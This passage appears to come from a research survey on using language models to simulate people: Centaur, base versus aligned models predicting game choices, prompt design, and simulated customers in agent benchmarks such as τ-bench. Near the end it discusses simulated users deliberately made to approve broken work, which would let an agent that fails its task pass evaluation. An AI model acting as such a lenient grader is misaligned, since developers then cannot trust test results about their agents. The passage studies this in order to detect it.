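If the researchers had surveyed only newcomers in the first year and the same people a year later, on the new version, they would have found a fall from 50% to 25%. The table shows that experience accounts for 15 points of this fall and the new version for 10. The two effects add up in this invented case, so the researchers could predict any one cell from the other three. If experience had mattered only with the old version, they would know not to extrapolate its effect to the next version.

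Isa and colleagues' experiment allows a stricter test of a mechanism. A researcher could fit the trial-and-error rule to people's choices at four of the machine's speeds, then use it to predict their choices at the fifth without refitting it. If the prediction succeeded, there would be some reason to trust the rule at untested speeds. The display experiment suggests that the rule might fail when people have different information, since they may then learn differently.

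Mechanisms that work over years are much harder to test. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how short experiments connect to long-term change in mixed populations of people and AI. At a workshop that Chen and colleagues held for 70 machine-learning researchers and social scientists, the barrier to progress that participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI interact. Without a theory, researchers don't know which mechanisms to test.

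Comparing versions also requires access to the old version, and companies regularly withdraw old models. Outside researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely, but they need the company's help to run the same comparison on a commercial assistant.

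## Can language models stand in for human participants?

Most of the findings so far came from studies that recruited people, and some were out of date within two years. A language model that predicted people well would be a far cheaper way to model them, and researchers could rerun it whenever an AI system changed. The idea is plausible because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people bargain, complain and change their minds.

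Researchers substitute language models for people in two ways. Some use a model to predict which option participants will choose in an experiment. Others use a model as a user simulator, which talks to an AI agent as a customer would. User simulators are harder to check because each message they write changes what the agent does next.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done before it.

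The table shows the probability that each model gave, on average, to the choice a person actually made (a geometric average).

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
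| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 19% | 15% | – |

In the second test, participants flew magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training data, but the underlying task was the same. The third test differed less from the training data than it appears to, because that data included similar tasks with more than three options. Still, Centaur predicted better than the specialized models in all but one of the familiar experiments, and each specialized model covers only one kind of task.

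Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people by understanding what they are doing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered its input on the four tasks where it had done best. They first replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed this order would have stopped predicting people, but Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four when the instructions were removed, and on two of the four when it saw only the participant's past choices.

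In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu trace much of the advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. Such patterns can raise a score a lot. Suppose people choosing between two options repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A rule that gives a repeat an 80% probability, and uses no other information about the task, would score 61% on the measure in the table.

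Centaur does use more than these patterns, because Liu and Ding found that it predicted people significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered inputs. When Binz and colleagues let it play one task from start to finish, with only its own choices as history, it averaged 54 points, compared with 53 for people. But *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks basic human limitations, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways.

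How much this matters depends on what the predictions are for. If a programmer has approved fifty requests in a row, her history is a good guide to whether she will approve the next one. But a designer who wants to know whether a new warning would make her stop and read needs a model that takes the warning into account. A model that relies on her history could miss the warning's effect.

### Before and after alignment training

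Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further, partly on people's approval of its answers, to produce an *aligned model* that works as an assistant. Most researchers who simulate people use aligned models, which are easier to instruct.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether this is the right choice. They compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models, each pair from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, including Akata and colleagues' games against GPT-4. They gave each model a game's rules and history, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words such as "accept" and "reject". They then checked which model in each pair had probabilities that correlated better with people's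 decisions.

They left out pairs in which either model put little probability on the available options, or in which neither predicted people even moderately well. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The last two rows of the table show the same comparison for decisions with no earlier rounds.

| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
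| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may lie | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The one-shot games were the 2,416 that Zhu, Peterson and colleagues had generated by computer. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. Aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

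The 235 comparisons are not independent, since many of the models are closely related and all were tested on the same decisions. But base models predicted better than aligned ones in each of the seven largest model families, so the result is not specific to one developer. It also held when both models in a pair received identical text. Aligned models still did worse when the models were told to predict what a human would do or to imagine a selfish player.

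Training for approval could explain both results. In theory, a common form of this training multiplies the base model's probability of each reply by exp(approval / λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The same rule kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy, with the value of a move in place of approval. Suppose people accept 90% of fair offers and 40% of insulting ones, and a base model has learned both rates. Raters have no preference between accepting and rejecting a fair offer, but they give accepting an insulting offer 1 more unit of approval than rejecting it. With λ = 0.5, training leaves the predicted acceptance rate for fair offers at 90% and raises the rate for insulting offers from 40% to 83%. The aligned model then predicts that people accept insulting offers almost as often as fair ones.

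In a one-shot game, players have no earlier insult to react to. Suppose 80% of people choose the sensible option and the base model's uncertain prediction is 60%. If raters also prefer the sensible option by 1 unit, training raises the prediction to 92%, which reduces the error from 20 percentage points to 12.

Some evidence fits this explanation. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium prediction, and aligned models' predictions were closer to equilibrium than base models' were. The explanation also fits Liu, Geng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o expected people to be more rational than they are. However, one-shot games are common in textbooks, so aligned models may have done well on them by giving textbook answers. Shapira and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary the approval training alone, so its role is plausible but unproven.

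A researcher who wants to predict repeated interactions between a person and a machine should therefore try a base model first. That may not be possible with the strongest commercial models, because their developers usually don't release the base versions.

### Instructions based on theory

Researchers can also improve an aligned model's predictions by changing its instructions, but they can easily find instructions that work for the wrong reason. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a dictator game with $20. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match people's offers perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense in a game with $5. Comparing the model's offers with those of more people who played the $20 game would not expose the problem. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" might match the same offers and still make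 sense with $5.

Manning and Horton therefore considered only instructions that express a theory of behaviour. They started with a game in which players request an amount of money and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than their opponent. They wrote instructions for different levels of strategic reasoning, as in level-k theory, and found the mixture of levels that best matched fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested this mixture on variants of the game. For comparison, they tried instructions based on historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types, which sometimes matched people in one variant but failed in others.

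For the main test, the researchers defined a population of 883,320 new games, some cooperative and some competitive, and drew 1,500 at random. They recruited 4,500 people, who each played one game. The simulated players, which the researchers had built with GPT-4o months earlier, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did.

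The 1,500 games were a random sample, so the result applies to the whole population of games, including the hundreds of thousands that nobody has played. It doesn't extend to games outside that population, or to later rounds, since the test covered only people's first attempts. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that an aligned model such as GPT-4o would have the most trouble in later rounds.

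### Simulated customers

Developers have to test a customer-service agent in conversation, because customers rarely explain everything at once. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. The agent can look things up and edit a database, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people who played the customer in the test's 165 tasks with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The paper combines six scores, each out of 100, into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people.

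Four of the scores concern behaviour. For each feature of the conversation, such as the share of short messages, the score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 7. The fifth score measures the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares how the simulator and people answered a survey about the agent.

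| Component | People compared with other people | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given in each message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for and giving clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index (average) | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style accounts for more than 40% of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. Someone who only wants to estimate the agent's success rate might not care about style and could choose a different simulator. GPT-4o scored only 71.2 on the index but estimated success rates more accurately than DeepSeek.

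Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job too easy. They gave names, order numbers and dates up front, where a real customer might only mention wanting to return something. They were also more polite. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in 15% of theirs. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often suggested another approach. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

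If simulators raised every agent's score by the same amount, developers could still use them to choose between agents. But a simulated customer who volunteers everything doesn't test how well an agent asks for information, and agents can differ in that skill. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time when the customer volunteers everything and 50% when the agent has to ask, while agent B succeeds 80% and 70% of the time. If simulated customers volunteer everything in 90% of conversations, A succeeds in 86% of them and B in 79%. If real customers do so in only 40%, A succeeds in 66% and B in 74%.

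Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 gave it much higher ratings for human-likeness and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, although it judged task success slightly more strictly. Customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic database check, so even a simulator that exactly reproduced the official success rate would not predict whether customers were satisfied.

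Describing these differences to a simulator did not fix them. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about people and tested them on 50 tasks. Some features became more humanlike, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in success rates grew. This was one small trial, and better instructions may exist.

### Which people does a simulator resemble?

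A simulator might match the average customer and still be wrong about many individual customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer to tasks where it always had, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

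| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers, by level of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

With speakers of Standard American English, the agent's average success rate was almost the same as with simulated customers, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Some of those errors were built into the design, since people could only match or exceed simulated customers who never succeeded, and could only match or fall below those who always did.

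The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. It reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers selected the two American groups by race as well as dialect, so they can't tell how much of the difference was due to language alone. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

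The choice of simulator also mattered. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with people did. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it handle confused customers. But some of the human errors may come from role-playing, since a participant can misread a written task about an order that a real customer would know well.

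### Simulators built from real conversations

Researchers can base simulated customers on real people. RealUserSim (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn records of people's conversations with chatbots into profiles of how those people behave. A general-purpose model can then act out each profile, as *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) explains. The RealUserSim paper also found that language models exaggerate traits described in handwritten instructions, and that the exaggeration varies from model to model. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues' instructions backfired.

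In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations, some of which came with the users' own accounts of what they had been thinking. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the goal partway through or not answering a clarifying question. On RealUserSim's measure of similarity to people, the simulator scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

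Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people and in 82 to 84% when three leading commercial models played the customers. With models trained to simulate customers, its success rate was within about 10 points of its rate with people. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, part of the gap could be due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent rather than the simulated customers being easier, and the trained simulators might be less accurate than they appear.

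The researchers then trained agents with MIMESIS. These agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine simulators that neither group had trained with, and the result held for all nine. This is good evidence that the benefit isn't tied to one simulator. But no people took part in the comparison, so the agents may have learned to deal with something simulators have in common.

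### Why looking human is not enough

Many researchers evaluate a simulator by how human its conversations look. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated conversations for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated and real conversations on eight dimensions, including length, emotion and feedback.

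In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such measures by deliberately introducing ten faults into simulators, such as dropping requirements, favouring one agent or approving broken work. They then checked whether each set of measures gave the faulty simulators lower scores. Three existing sets, including VISTA's, each detected only five or six of the ten faults.

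Simulated users who approve broken work are especially dangerous in a test because they would pass an agent that doesn't do its job. VISTA's measures almost always gave groups of these users higher scores than normal groups. A measure based on the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* ranked the normal group higher only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers' new measures detected all ten faults, and one of them identified this fault perfectly when every user in a group had it. When only half of the users had it, even the best of the new measures of group behaviour did no better than chance.

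Another fault, cutting conversations short, made the simulators look more realistic. The normal simulators talked for longer than real users, so shorter conversations were closer to the human average, even though they left the simulated users no time to inspect the work and ask for corrections.

The researchers also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things like apps and designs. One simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, came closest to the overall behaviour of real users. But a developer choosing between agents would have done better with a less realistic simulator, from a benchmark called SimulatorArena. When the simulators were used to rank nine agents, it put 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as real users' reactions did, compared with 26 for the Claude-based simulator.

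### A test for simulated people

A reader can apply one test to any claim that a language model can replace people. *Did the researchers compare it with people on the quantity it will be used to predict, in a setting they had not used to tune it?*

Suppose a developer wants to use a language model to simulate programmers and predict whether a new approval screen would help them catch dangerous commands. The developer should test the simulator on an earlier redesign that played no part in building it, comparing the predicted change in catch rate with the change among real programmers. A simulator can write convincing messages, or match the catch rate on the old screen, and still fail to predict how a new screen would change that rate.

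Manning and Horton's simulated players pass this test for first attempts at games in their population. Centaur passes for predicting a participant's next choice from earlier choices, but Liu and Ding's results cast doubt on its predictions about the effect of new instructions. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study fail because they barely predicted which medical scenarios real people would find difficult.

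Researchers can check a simulator against people without repeating every simulated conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check that the agents rank the same. Seshadri and colleagues' results are a reason to recruit people from different user groups for those tasks.

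Developers can also use the smaller set to correct a simulator's estimate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of thousands of simulated conversations. On 200 tasks that the developer also tries with people, its success rate is 15 points lower with people than with the simulator, so the corrected estimate is 65%. The precision of this estimate depends on how often the person and the simulator get different results on the same task:

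typical error = √((share of tasks with different results − 0.15²) / 200)

The typical error is 2.7 points if the results differ on 17% of tasks and 3.4 points if they differ on 25%. The developer would also get a typical error of 3.4 points from the 200 people alone, so at 25% the thousands of simulated conversations would not make the estimate more accurate.
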